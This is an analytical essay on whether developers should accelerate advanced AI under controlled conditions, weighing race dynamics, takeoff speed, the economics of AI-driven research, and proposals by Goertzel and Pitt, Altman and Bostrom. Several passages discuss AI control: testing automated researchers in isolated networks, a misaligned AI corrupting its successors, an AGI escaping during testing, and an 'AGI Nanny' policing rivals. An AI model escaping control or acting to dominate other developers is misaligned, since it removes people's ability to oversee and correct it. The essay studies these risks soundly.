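# Should advanced AI be accelerated under controlled conditions if the race to it cannot be undone?

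## The question, the argument and its terms

Since the 1960s, some researchers have expected machines to surpass people at intellectual work and then take over designing better machines. The leading AI companies now aim to automate their own research. People who take this prospect seriously disagree about how fast AI should be developed. Some want a halt, or a slowdown lasting many years. Some want developers to slow down only as much as their lead over rivals allows. Others think that nobody can stop the race and that waiting will make its outcome worse. They conclude that developers should build advanced AI sooner, while they can still do so under controlled conditions.

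No single text sets out this last argument in full. Its main statements come to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies and governments will not call off the race to superintelligence, and nobody can undo its result.
2. Delay makes the outcome more open-ended and harder to control.
3. Controlled conditions are available now or will be soon.
4. Therefore developers should shorten the timeline under those conditions.

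Premise 1 is disputed over whether laws or treaties could stop the race and whether speeding up even helps a country that is racing. Lock-in, the prospect of a regime or a set of values that becomes practically impossible to change, also bears on premise 1, which treats the result as permanent. Premise 2 depends on whether delay lets unused computing power pile up (an "overhang") and new competitors enter. The record of tests and safeguards so far is evidence about premise 3. A person could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. If a step is irreversible, that is a reason to keep the choice open until more is known (economists call the value of doing so "option value"), and the need to hurry is only as great as the loss from a year's delay.

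The argument assumes that nobody can stop the race but somebody can speed it up. These assumptions are in tension, but both can be true if stopping the race takes agreement among all the racers and speeding it up takes only one of them. Because of this difference, proving that a pause would fail does not prove that acceleration would work.

### AGI, superintelligence, timeline and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Definitions vary slightly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts AI as AGI only if it matches the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, and supposes that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.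 It cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose estimates gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have shortened quickly since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it already exists.

The timeline is the time from now until AGI or superintelligence exists, and to accelerate AI is to shorten it. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which could be slow (years) or fast (months or less). A shorter timeline is easily confused with a faster takeoff. In one scenario, AGI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence six years later. In another, AGI arrives only in 2036, but superintelligence follows within five months. The first scenario has the shorter timeline, yet it gives people far more time to react once AI reaches roughly human level. Someone who wants AGI sooner may want it for that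 reason.

A government that pays for more chip factories and a company that hands its research over to AI systems both bring the date forward, but the company's method could also make the takeoff fast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) thinks this second method might be extremely dangerous. It would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and public understanding. It would also make the jump from one model to the next larger, leaving society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems, and it could let one misaligned AI corrupt all its successors. Anthropic, which is using this method, acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors might raise the risk of people losing control.

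Accelerating is also different from declining to slow down. A legislature that votes down a moratorium leaves the pace of development unchanged. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended acceleration, in the form of a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI. Many objections to a pause, such as that it would be unenforceable or that rivals would ignore it, support only rejecting a moratorium. The argument concludes in favour of something like the commission's programme, and that conclusion depends on premise 2.

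### What "controlled conditions" can mean

Controlled conditions are arrangements that let developers test, limit, delay or stop a system before its effects become irreversible. Advocates of speed have had quite different arrangements in mind.

One form of controlled conditions is a single project with a secure lead. If no rival is close behind, the project can use some of its lead for testing without losing the race. The arrangement fails if the lead is thin or if someone steals the technology. If it succeeds, it leaves a great deal of power in one organisation.

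In staged release with testing, developers release a system of moderate power, watch what goes wrong, and fix it before they release a stronger one. This works only if the steps between models stay small, which is why larger jumps would do so much damage.

Under a pause at the end, developers move quickly until they are about to build or deploy superintelligence, then stop for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The plan depends on whether they recognise that point when they reach it and whether they can stay paused despite competition.

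These arrangements can conflict. A project guarding its lead has reason to keep its systems secret, while staged release requires the public to use them. Anyone who claims that controlled conditions are available therefore has to specify them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes some quite concrete ones: limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, isolated networks for testing automated researchers, and ways to pause particular workloads in data centres. The paper lists these as things policymakers should develop and describes the reliable use of AI to oversee AI as an unsolved problem. On this account, premise 3 depends more on "soon" than on "now".

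### The singularity hypothesis and its critics

Much of the urgency in premise 1 goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good meant a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

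Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) popularized the term "singularity" and predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. No such machine existed when the thirty years ended in 2023, but Vinge's reasoning has held up better than his date. He argued that people could not prevent the singularity, because humans compete and the technology allows it, but that they could still set its initial conditions. This argument already contains premise 1 and the hope behind premise 3. The singularity now means a hypothetical point after which AI-driven technological change is too fast for people to direct or reverse.

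*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), the fullest philosophical attack on the idea, breaks it into three claims: machines' general intelligence will grow through self-improvement, the growth will accelerate, and it will last until it produces a fundamental break in human history. Defenders usually picture a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. This is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the quantity approaches infinity at a finite date, unlike exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time.

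Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. His quarrel is with the growth. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, he argues, and there are specific reasons to expect a slowdown:

- Good ideas get harder to find. New drugs per billion dollars of research spending fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, and computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because firms put in far more labour and capital as research productivity fell eighteenfold.
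- One bottleneck is enough to slow a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but not the last tenth, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster.
- Growth runs into physical limits such as energy, capital and the size of atoms.
- Exponential increases in computing power have bought only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings.

David Chalmers argued that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that returns do not diminish over many rounds of self-improvement.

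The point about chess is weaker than it looks. Ord observes that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so when a player's rating rises linearly, their odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Nobody has settled which scale is the natural one for intelligence. The point about ideas is stronger, but many defenders already include it in their models. The remaining question is whether the workforce of AI researchers can grow fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the research.

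Ord's own analysis supports part of Thorstad's scepticism. Economists often model self-improvement with an equation in which capability *A* grows at a rate proportional to some power of *A*. If the power is exactly 1, growth is exponential; if it is above 1, capability reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this second result arises because the equation treats improvement as continuous. Real improvement happens in loops that take time, such as decades for a new way of printing chips or months for a better training run. Unless the length of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, capability cannot reach infinity in finite time, however much each loop adds. He thinks it more likely that growth rates will rise as machines replace people in the loop, followed by steady exponential growth at machine speed and then a plateau. People might still be unable to direct this growth, even though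 it would not be a singularity in the mathematical sense.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Until recently both sides had to argue from analogies, but by 2026 there were measurements, mostly from the companies themselves. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026 AI was doing 1% of the company's research and development with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August it was doing 26%. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August.

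Heavy use of AI does not prove that it is making discoveries. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot helping with the apple harvest, and starts from several researchers' observation that agents so far take only the low-hanging fruit. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Contributors had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each percentage point of improvement cost $2,500 of human work. The Decoder reported that six AI models started from an already highly optimised version with up to $10,000 each to spend, and that agents have made only small contributions so far.

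The most careful attempt to measure the feedback comes from nine economists. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress becomes "self-sustaining", meaning that it keeps accelerating with no further growth in human researchers, training compute or other outside inputs. In their model that happens when

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1.

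Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The response of capability to algorithms is estimated at 6.5, based on the relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The remaining term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

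The economists estimate that it does not. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain, which works out to 9% per point. The gain would have had to be about ninefold to reach the threshold. The economists also think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain.

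I would not lean hard on the gap between 9 and 15, however.

The 9% figure is an average over a period in which the benefit was rising. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. If tenfold replaces threefold in the formula and research effort stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% figure. Research effort has probably grown faster as well, which would raise the threshold again. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

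Chan and colleagues look further ahead, to the point where AI does all the research. Their model of software quality *A* is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ,

where *E* is research labour, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra researchers add. Under full automation better software means more or better researchers, so *E* rises in step with *A*, and progress accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. Historical data from three fields of AI research give averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after some 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today. A year's advance would then take about five weeks.

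This calculation describes a situation that does not yet exist, and its inputs are uncertain. In two of the three fields, the plausible range for the ratio of λ to β extends below 1, where progress fades. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to better ideas may have come from more chips. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it.

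### Premise 1 without a singularity

Premise 1 is that the race will go on and that its result is permanent. Whether the race goes on hardly depends on whether a singularity is coming. Competitors race if they believe the winner might take everything, and Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of world domination through superintelligence could set off an arms race. Even if Thorstad is right about growth, the race would continue unless the racers came to agree with him. It might also slow for unrelated reasons. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

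The claim of permanence is more open to challenge. If AI keeps improving at a steady pace, a rival a few months behind stays a few months behind, developers find the faults in one generation of systems in time to fix the next, and no single event has to go right the first time. In that case, the argument for hurrying is much weaker, and so is the argument for a halt, to the extent that it rests on one sudden and final mistake.

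Steady progress could still be fast. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an explosion, but twenty years is not long for a legal system to adapt. Acceleration could also be limited to mathematics, software and other work that computers can check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration in all fields. A government could use these specialized systems to entrench itself without any machine that is generally superintelligent. The result would be hard to undo, but it would happen gradually, giving people more chances to notice and resist.

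If the explosion happens, premise 1 is at its strongest, but premise 3 becomes doubtful because sudden gains in capability leave less time to put safeguards in place. Staged release in particular needs that time between one system and the next.

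## The case that AI built sooner is easier to control

The people who first argued for building AGI early wanted more of that time. They expected that early systems would improve slowly and that few groups could build them, but thought both advantages would shrink every year.

### Goertzel and Pitt: "sooner not later"

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) made an early version of this argument in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They were working on OpenCog, an open-source project to create AGI. By "Friendliness" they meant, roughly, that an AGI acts for the benefit of people. They did not think anyone could guarantee this, so they proposed nine ways to improve the odds. The last is "Develop advanced AGI sooner not later".

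Goertzel and Pitt start from a claim close to premise 1. They imagined an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that would convince the public and governments that human-level AGI was near. After it, they thought, some countries might ban the research, but others would continue it for the benefits, and the technology would advance faster than treaties could be negotiated. A secret AGI project would also be much harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test. A ban that some countries ignored might even do harm, because it would leave the work to governments that cared less about ethics. A ban before the Sputnik moment would have to separate AGI research from the ordinary AI in search engines and trading systems, and a workshop of a dozen experts had failed to agree on a test for this. Goertzel and Pitt allowed one exception: if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment, governments might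 have time to write treaties.

Having ruled out a ban, Goertzel and Pitt asked how else ethics could keep up with engineering. Ideally, progress would be slow enough for researchers to revise their ideas about safety as they learned from each new system. A world government could enforce that pace, but none exists. They also considered an "AGI Nanny", an AGI with the power to police the world and block anything more advanced until people understood it. But building the Nanny would take great advances in AGI, and they did not know how it could come to power ethically, which left starting early as their remaining option.

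The speed of an AGI project depends on its tools as well as its ideas. Hardware, programming languages and algorithms keep improving, so the same AGI design will take less time to develop in ten years than it does today, and even less in twenty. In 2012, practical work was so slow that ethical theory was in no danger of falling behind. Goertzel and Pitt therefore concluded that researchers should do as much of the practical work as possible before the tools improved.

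Suppose, as an invented example, that a design needs eight years of development with present tools, and that in ten years better tools will make the work four times as fast. A team that starts now finishes in year eight, while one that waits ten years finishes in year twelve, after two years of work. The early start brings AGI forward by four years, but it gives people eight years instead of two to study and correct the system as it grows.

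Goertzel and Pitt also warned that later, once computing power was abundant, people with little concern for ethics could rush ahead by brute force. They wanted early AGI research to advance alongside internet tools that would help people with opposing views reach agreement, so that developers could base the goals of the first powerful AGIs on widely shared values.

This plan depends on the early team finishing. If it falls short of AGI, whoever builds on its research later, with better tools, will complete the final stage even faster than if nobody had started early. The risk is greatest for an open-source project, because anyone can copy the code. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that malicious groups might do so, but answered that terrorists had so far made little use of dangerous public knowledge and that secret projects are also vulnerable to traitors and thieves.

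OpenCog did not reach AGI while the tools were slow, but Goertzel and Pitt were right about the hardware. The companies that now lead the field got ahead by training very large neural networks with enormous computing power, which is roughly the brute-force route the two hoped to pre-empt. It is impossible to tell whether a bigger effort in 2012 would have made us safer today, since it might only have led to today's AI sooner.

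### Altman's two-by-two

Eleven years later, the argument came from OpenAI, a company with the means to act on it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, set out a strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. One passage divides possible futures into four, according to whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. Altman wrote there that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest of the four. Readers on the forum LessWrong picked out this passage for debate in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*.

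He gave two reasons for preferring a short timeline. The first was that it seemed "more amenable to coordination". He did not elaborate, but he probably meant that a handful of companies could agree more easily than the larger and more varied group that might exist later. The second was that a short timeline would leave less of a computing overhang and so make a slow takeoff more likely. He mainly wanted a slow takeoff, because it would give people more time to learn from experience how to make AI safe and how to adapt to it.

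The second reason confused some readers. One objected in the LessWrong discussion that a very short timeline would leave more unused capacity, since developers would reach AGI before they had bought all the chips they could afford. Another answered that Altman must be comparing the present with a world in which work on AGI stops for ten years. By then chips might be so good that AGI could run on a small cluster, or even a laptop. The first reader accepted this but pointed out that "ten-year timeline" can mean either ten years of steady research or a ten-year pause after which researchers build AGI almost at once.

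The overhang argument applies mainly to the second history. If AGI turns out to be hard to build, researchers will use better chips as they arrive, and less unused capacity will pile up. Altman's reasoning is therefore a much stronger objection to pausing AI research while chipmakers carry on than to a timeline that is long because the problem is difficult. How large an overhang a pause would create is a separate, empirical question.

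A slow takeoff after a long timeline looks better than Altman's choice, a slow takeoff after a short one, because it would give people extra time before takeoff as well as during it. His preference makes sense only if the first option is hard to get. A company also can't choose a slow takeoff directly. It can only shorten the timeline and hope that a slow takeoff follows. If takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, the company may give up years of preparation without slowing takeoff.

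The rest of OpenAI's post explains how the company meant to use a slow takeoff. Staged release would leave people with fewer situations in which they had only "one shot to get it right". Altman wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He also expected restraint later on: leading projects would probably need to slow down together at critical moments, and OpenAI would change its plans if releasing models came to do more harm than good. (His proposals in 2026 are different.)

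He repeated the preference in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, adding that OpenAI had optimised for short timelines and slow takeoff. *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?* objects that reducing the number of one-shot situations is not enough unless it falls to zero. No policy, including a long delay, could meet that standard. But the objection does identify the danger that trial and error cannot handle, one that first appears in a system already too powerful to correct.

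### What "open-ended" means

According to premise 2, delay makes the outcome more open-ended. Over time, researchers discover more routes to AGI, more companies and governments take part, and AGI gets cheaper to build. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence gets cheaper to build each year and that the number of groups building it is rising rapidly. They thought that stopping its development would take something like worldwide surveillance, and that even this might fail.

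These trends widen the range of possible outcomes and reduce what a decision made now can achieve. An agreement among five companies covers the whole field if only those five can build the most advanced AI, but it leaves out forty-five if fifty can. New ways of building AI have a similar effect, because a safety method designed for today's neural networks may not work on whatever replaces them.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever's proposals included a yearly limit on the growth of AI capabilities, which the leading projects could agree among themselves, and an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They did not conclude from falling costs and the growing number of developers that anyone should hurry. Those trends are a reason to hurry only if the people who could build AGI now would handle it better than those who would come later.

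The case for building AI while few developers can do so assumes that later developers would be less careful than the present leaders. That is a large assumption, often made by people who would benefit from it. Some later developers might be more careful, and a wider range of outcomes includes better ones as well as worse. Goertzel and Pitt wanted AI developed quickly but without concentrated control. They distrusted self-appointed elites who claimed to know what was best for everyone, and thought open development was probably preferable to secret work by a select group. Someone who shares their view can still worry about cheap computing power, but cannot treat a growing number of developers as purely a loss.

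The word "open" is ambiguous here. It can mean that the outcome is hard to predict, but other writers use it as praise for a future in which people can still change their minds, and they fear closing that future too early. A future can be open in one sense and not the other. With fifty independent developers, nobody can predict the outcome, but a government also has fewer ways to change course. With one dominant project, the outcome may be easier to predict, while everyone outside the project has little say in it. Delay could therefore preserve some choices, such as whether to build superintelligence at all, and eliminate others, such as an agreement among only five companies.

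### What an early start has to achieve

Delay also does some good, because safety researchers learn more and governments can prepare. The case for building AI sooner therefore holds only if control becomes harder faster than safety knowledge improves.

The earlier example gives a way to think about the exchange. The team that starts now gives up ten years in which people could have prepared without an advanced system, and gains six more years of working with one. In general, the exchange is worth making if

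(years gained with advanced systems) × (value of such a year, relative to a year without them) > (years given up).

With the invented numbers, a year spent with an advanced system must be worth more than 10/6 (about 1.7) years without one. This condition may be easy to meet when researchers have nothing to experiment on, but it becomes harder to meet as existing systems become more useful to study.

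The blogger Scott Alexander examined such exchanges in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He had not asked OpenAI what it was thinking, so he reconstructed the best arguments he had heard for going fast:

- A responsible developer with a two-year lead can spend it only once. If it slows down now, researchers get two extra years to stop chatbots from saying bad things. If it waits until just before AI becomes dangerous, they get two extra years to study systems that might invent weapons. The developer should therefore keep racing and save its lead. (Bostrom's 2026 case for moving fast and then pausing is similar.)
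- People could probably cope with an AI somewhat smarter than they are, and could learn a lot from it, so the interval before a vastly smarter one should be long. If researchers have already found the efficient algorithms, further gains will need giant computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. If they have not, the AI might find the algorithms itself and leap ahead unnoticed.
- At some point an AI will do something really frightening, and governments and scientists will respond. It would be better for this to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before.

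Alexander doubted all of these. Leads had not lasted. DeepMind thought it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI caught up. Within months of OpenAI's advances in language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones, and small startups soon matched OpenAI's image generator. He thought the research had moved everyone forward together. The expected date for superintelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus had also moved from 2043 to 2031, which would leave safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander suspected, though, that the forecasters had overreacted.

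He also asked whether the later time was worth so much more. The safety researchers he talked to were already busy with existing systems and would have preferred to understand those before the next generation arrived. One told him that the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. These were private conversations, not a survey, but they fit the formula. The case for an early start was probably strongest when Goertzel and Pitt wrote, and each capable system released since has weakened it by giving researchers something to study without further acceleration.

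The benefits of gradual change do not require full speed either. Alexander observed that a developer who wanted society to adapt would release one system, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within a few months. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them. OpenAI could answer that rivals would not have waited, but then it would be moving fast because of competition rather than to make the transition gradual.

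Altman's point about coordination has a similar problem. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion found it plausible that short timelines could help companies coordinate, but only if the companies were really trying. The contributor thought that ChatGPT had both shortened timelines and intensified the race, and that OpenAI had done too little to make up for it. If an early release draws in new competitors, the developer may lose the small field that was its reason for moving early.

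Even a lasting lead would not be enough by itself. If costs keep falling, others will build AGI too, however careful the first project is, and that project makes them safer only if it uses its lead to do so. It could share its safety methods, use its AI to strengthen other people's defences, or persuade governments to require the safety practices it has learned. At the extreme, it could prevent anyone else from building AGI, which is roughly the AGI Nanny and raises the same question of who put it in charge.

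OpenAI's charter made one promise of this general kind. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Alexander welcomed the promise but asked who would decide whether a project qualified. The promise would also do little to address premise 2, the fear of careless latecomers, because it offered help only to projects OpenAI already trusted.

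### The criticism of OpenAI's chip plans

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Critics quickly noticed that this conflicted with his post from the year before. One asked in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* why anyone worried about an overhang would speed up chip production. If there was no good answer, the critic thought, Altman had probably used the two-by-two to justify something he already wanted to do.

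Building more chip factories does conflict with Altman's argument for a slow takeoff. He expected a shortage of computing power to slow developers down, because progress would have to wait for new chips, and more factories would shorten that wait. Factories take years to build, so most of their chips would arrive late, when his argument requires chips to be scarce. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* he had even suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used for new models.

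If developers use every new chip for frontier AI as soon as it is available, they don't build up a stock of unused chips that could cause a sudden jump in capabilities after a pause, and they can watch for problems as their systems grow. This does not help much with a takeoff driven by better algorithms, because developers can switch their chips to a new algorithm as soon as someone finds one, and having more chips lets them run more copies of the improved system.

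Altman's own explanations have been about demand. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he predicts that computing power will be "the currency of the future" and perhaps the most precious commodity in the world. Fortune (2025) quoted him at a data-centre site in Texas as saying that everything OpenAI was building would not be enough to serve demand for ChatGPT. Demand may be a good business reason to build data centres, but it does not answer the criticism about overhang.

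The chip plans do not prove the two-by-two wrong, because a company can act against a sound argument. OpenAI did not always rush, either. Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion pointed out that the company's GPT-4 paper described delaying the model's release to avoid accelerating the race. But the early-start argument relies on developers to give up commercial advantages later, when those advantages are greatest, and the chip plans make that harder to count on.

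*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, discusses a 2025 essay in which Altman declared that the world had passed the event horizon and that takeoff had begun. If he was right, it was too late to choose between a short and a long timeline, and the remaining task was to keep the takeoff slow. By his 2023 reasoning, a rapid expansion of computing power would make that harder.

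## The case for reaching AGI fast and pausing before deployment

Altman expected the leading projects to slow down together at critical moments, but he did not work out when they should stop or for how long. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate both. He sums up his answer as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have AGI, then be ready to pause before they deploy it. No other work combines acceleration and control in as much detail. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing the risk of human extinction.

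### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as some critics do. A patient with advanced heart disease can expect to live a few more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. A bypass operation might kill the patient, but if it succeeds it will add many healthy years. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how dangerous the operation is, whether a better surgeon may soon be available, and how good life would be afterwards.

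In the analogy, everyone alive is the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. Refusing to build it is therefore not a safe choice for people alive today. In his simplest model, where the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, launching is the better choice even if the risk of extinction is as high as 97%. But a patient can also wait for a safer operation, and most of the paper is about how long to wait.

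In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. On an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later, extinction would be a far greater loss. Bostrom had planned an impersonal analysis too, but he wrote in a note at the head of the LessWrong version that it "might never get done". He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, infinite ethics and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He thinks these matter but would obscure simpler points.

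### Two phases and the safety windfall

Bostrom splits the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 runs from now until developers could deploy AGI. Phase 2 is any further delay they choose before deploying it on a large scale.

He expects safety research to go differently in each. During Phase 1, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they don't have the system that matters most. Once they have it, they can run it in a restricted environment, look for the ways it fails, and use its own abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". It fades as researchers solve the easier problems, so he divides Phase 2 into four parts:

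- **2a** lasts 0.3 years (about 3.6 months) in his scenarios, with the risk of catastrophe falling at a rate of 70% a year.
- **2b** lasts a year, and the risk falls by 25%.
- **2c** lasts five years, with progress back to roughly the Phase 1 rate of 5% or 10% a year.
- **2d** has no end, and the risk falls by only 2% a year.

Risk here means the probability that launching at that moment would kill everyone. Phase 2a multiplies it by 0.3^0.3, or about 0.70, and Phase 2b multiplies it by 0.75. Together they roughly halve it in 1.3 years. Phase 1 research that lowered the risk by 5% a year would take more than twelve years to do the same.

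The idea that safety work goes best near the end is not new. One objection to slowing down listed in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* is that perhaps developers should get as close as they can to dangerous AI, then stop and work on safety. Bostrom's developers go further and build the real system before they collect the windfall.

An example shows how the windfall can justify speeding up. Suppose that launching AGI today would carry a 50% risk, that AGI is five years away at the present pace, and that Phase 1 research lowers the risk by 5% a year. Bostrom's rates then give these results:

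| Plan | Phase 1 | Pause | Launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace, no pause | 5 years | none | year 5 | 39% |
| Slightly faster, then pause | 3.7 years | 1.3 years | year 5 | 22% |
| Normal pace, then pause | 5 years | 1.3 years | year 6.3 | 20% |
| AGI at once, then pause | none | 1.3 years | year 1.3 | 26% |

If launch must happen in year five, reaching AGI a little early and pausing until then lowers the risk from 39% to 22%, because the first year with the real system improves safety much more than the last years of Phase 1.

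The windfall alone does not explain why anyone should want AGI immediately, because a developer who keeps to the normal pace and then pauses also collects it, and launches at a lower risk (20% instead of 26%). But when Bostrom lets the decision-maker control both phases in this scenario, the best plan is to have AGI immediately and launch 1.3 years later. The five years saved outweigh the extra six percentage points of risk because people would otherwise die or miss a better life while waiting. The windfall is a reason to pause and sometimes a reason to hurry a little, but most of the case for hurrying comes from the harm of delay. A person who cared only about preventing extinction would choose the slower plan.

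The best plan also depends on the initial risk and on how far away AGI is. In the same five-year scenario, if the initial risk is 80% or higher, the best plan has no acceleration and a pause of 2.2 to 5.7 years. No pause is worthwhile in that scenario if the initial risk is 1%. If AGI is ten years away, some acceleration is worthwhile even at an initial risk of 80%, and the best launch date is 2.8 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived.

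Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the length of Phase 1 very much, since it depends on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. He also thinks a small change in the length of the pause probably matters more than an equally small change in the date of AGI. So by his own account, "slow to berth" is the more useful half of the advice.

The rates are assumptions too. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect a windfall but no data on its size, and part of the windfall depends on using AI to help make AI safe, which Chan and colleagues consider an unsolved problem. In his model, acceleration also has no side effects. Developers can shorten Phase 1 to nothing without attracting new rivals or making the jump to AGI larger, though Ord fears a larger jump when AI takes over AI research.

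During Phase 2, an AGI might escape or someone might steal it, but in the basic model an AI catastrophe can happen only at launch. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous as AGI approaches, for example because weaker AI systems help people make biological weapons. In the five-year scenario with an initial risk of 80%, doubling the death rate during Phase 2 shortens the best pause from 2.2 years to 1.3. But a higher death rate is a poor way to model an AGI that escapes during testing, because after an escape there would be no launch decision left to make.

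### Testing instead of a fixed date

In Bostrom's testing model, the decision-maker no longer knows how risky the system is or chooses a launch date in advance. The initial risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the decision-maker considers all seven equally likely. Safety work lowers the true risk on the same schedule as before, and researchers run a test each time the risk falls by another 20%. The probability that the system fails a test equals its risk at that moment. After each test, the decision-maker updates the seven probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, and decides whether to launch or keep working.

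Suppose AGI already exists and the risk, averaged over the seven possibilities, starts at 50%. After about two months of work, the risk has fallen to 40% and the first test is due. If the system passes, the estimate drops to about 24%; if it fails, the estimate rises to about 64%. The next test comes after seven months. If progress in 2c is 5% a year, the third comes only in the twentieth month, so the windfall period yields just two results. Bostrom acknowledges that such tests can usually separate a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

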